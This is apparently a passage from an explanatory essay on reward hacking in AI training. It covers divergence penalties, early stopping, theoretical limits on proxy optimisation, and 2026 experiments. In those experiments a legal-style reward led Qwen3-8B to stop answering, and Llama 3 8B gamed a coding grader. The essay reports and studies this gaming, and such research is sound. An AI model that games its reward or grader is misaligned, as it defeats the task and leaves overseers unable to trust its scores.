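Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy rises by 0.4. The goal must then rise by at least 0.20 if χ² is 0.25, but it could fall by as much as 0.52 if χ² is 4.

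Developers of chatbots already use a similar penalty, based on the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty instead, which is much harsher on behaviour that used to be rare. If something goes from happening once in 10,000 times to once in 100, it adds about 0.98 to χ² but only 0.05 to the KL divergence. They also compare the situations that the policies reach, not only the actions they choose. A car that steers normally except for one turn off a bridge chooses almost the same actions as a safe driver, but after that turn it is in the river instead of on the road.

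In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and chatbot training, optimising the proxy without a penalty always led to reward hacking. Penalising unusual situations gave better results on the true reward than penalising unusual actions in every setting. The chi-squared penalty often did better than the KL penalty and depended less on choosing the right penalty strength.

A developer can't calculate r without measuring the true reward, so the strength of the penalty is partly a guess. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of one, but someone still has to specify how strongly those proxies correlate with the true reward.

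The penalty also discourages useful departures from the base policy as much as harmful ones. L is infinite for anything the base policy never does, so the penalty rules it out however useful it might be. This drawback is acceptable when the base policy is already safe, but serious when the aim is to discover something new, such as a better treatment for diabetes.

Evidence on the ordinary KL penalty is discouraging. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, if enormous rewards are common enough, some policy has a very high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. The chi-squared bound avoids this problem if the proxy has finite variance under the base policy.

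### Stopping early

If a penalty mostly works by ending training sooner, a developer might instead just stop training at the right moment. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for that moment in small artificial worlds, such as grids that a simulated agent has to cross. They drew true and proxy rewards at random and trained agents on the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Real developers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure doesn't measure how often over-optimisation happens in practice, but the experiments do show that the problem isn't limited to language models.

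They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face. Each turn can take the path further from the proxy's direction, and eventually the path may run against the true reward. Neth's robot met the same obstacle when it ran out of resources and could add happiness only by removing beauty.

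Suppose the developer knows that the true reward points within 30° of the proxy. Any step within 60° of the proxy's direction is then within 90° of the true reward's direction, so it can't lower the true reward. The rule is therefore to stop training when its path turns more than 60° from the proxy. In the experiments, this always prevented the true reward from falling, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Reward is lost because the rule allows for the worst case within 30°, and the actual case is usually more favorable.

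### The Goldilocks result

How far a system can safely pursue a proxy may also depend on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyses an agent that pursues a fixed proxy based on outcomes. If the agent is extremely capable, the result will fall below a chosen safety threshold unless the proxy contains at least D/p bits of information about the true goal. The value p is the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing a random objective.

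The paper's "Goldilocks' Law" concerns less capable agents. However little information the designers can convey, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation makes the agent do better than one that knows nothing. This holds whenever policies that look equally good to an uninformed agent sometimes differ in their true value. A crude proxy can therefore improve the results of a limited optimiser but ruin those of a stronger one.

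To test the first result with numbers, suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and pursuing a random objective corresponds to 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes.

The paper treats an outcome as a complete record of the future, so p would be tiny. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, which isn't how people's preferences work. Anyone who would hate a blackout at noon would hate one a minute later. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value. If the agent had a 10% chance of reaching some group, the minimum would be only 23 bits. The paper predicts that groups will be about as hard to reach as single outcomes, but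 this prediction assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. These small minimums mean only that the theorem doesn't rule out a short description being safe, not that one would be.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what an agent can achieve. That seems too pessimistic, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves.

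Finally, it assumes that the designers fix the proxy in advance, but in practice they can collect new ratings as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model at each of k stages would add βd log k to the gold score, if α and β stayed constant. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* recommends continual learning of this kind.

Goldilocks' Law establishes that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, but not how to find them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The first claim is too strong as a general claim, because the best-of-n formula did predict the effect of much heavier optimisation, although only because the gold scores were available to fit it. Gao and colleagues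 add that their formulas may fail once a system is capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

### Reward hacking measured in 2026

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to sound like a lawyer. The reward depended on citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

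| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the researchers cut every response off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions put the answer at the end, so long responses were often cut off before reaching it. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The higher accuracy on answered questions is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model could still reason as well as before.

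Training included a light KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse. The experiment is a useful example of how a system can satisfy a reward completely and become almost useless. Because the reward was deliberately bad, the experiment isn't evidence of how often commercial developers make such mistakes.

In a coding test, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a hacking rate of 48% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Other models trained to follow instructions had higher rates. But when the researchers probed the models directly, Llama showed the strongest grasp of how the grader worked. They suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking. If so, a model with a low hacking rate may still have learned how to hack.

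### One score or several

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to compression. A single score has to represent many human values, so very different answers can receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument might score equally, though the fabrication takes less work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that compression alone doesn't make hacking inevitable, because one score can rank answers perfectly for a particular task. Hacking comes from information that the score omits or gets wrong. Splitting a score into parts should therefore help only if the parts add information or developers combine them differently.

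The legal reward failed because none of its three parts measured whether the model had answered correctly. Adding a 1-point bonus for correct answers might not have been enough. Citations, jargon and length could together earn up to 6 points more than an average response, so a model might still have given up the bonus to score higher on style.

Minimum standards avoid this kind of trade. If a response without an answer received the lowest possible score, jargon could not raise it. Sahoo and Shenk likewise recommend making the reward depend on whether the model commits to an answer. Multiplying the parts, as the AI Economist did with equality and income, has a similar effect because the product is zero if either part is zero. But a model could meet a standard for answering by writing "yes" every time, so the developers would also have to check whether the answers were correct.

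Developers can also train several reward models for the same goal and use the lowest score. If each makes a large error on one answer in a thousand, as in the earlier example, and the errors are independent, two reward models will both make a large error on only one answer in a million. The second model adds little protection if both overrate long answers. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, though according to one paper's title they "do not eliminate" it.

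Separate measures are also useful when the system isn't rewarded for raising them. During training, Sahoo and Shenk recorded a correctness score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Their figures imply that the average score on the 320 test questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, because a model that guesses at random scores about the same as one that doesn't answer. The collapse was obvious from the share of questions answered, which fell from 90% to 11%.
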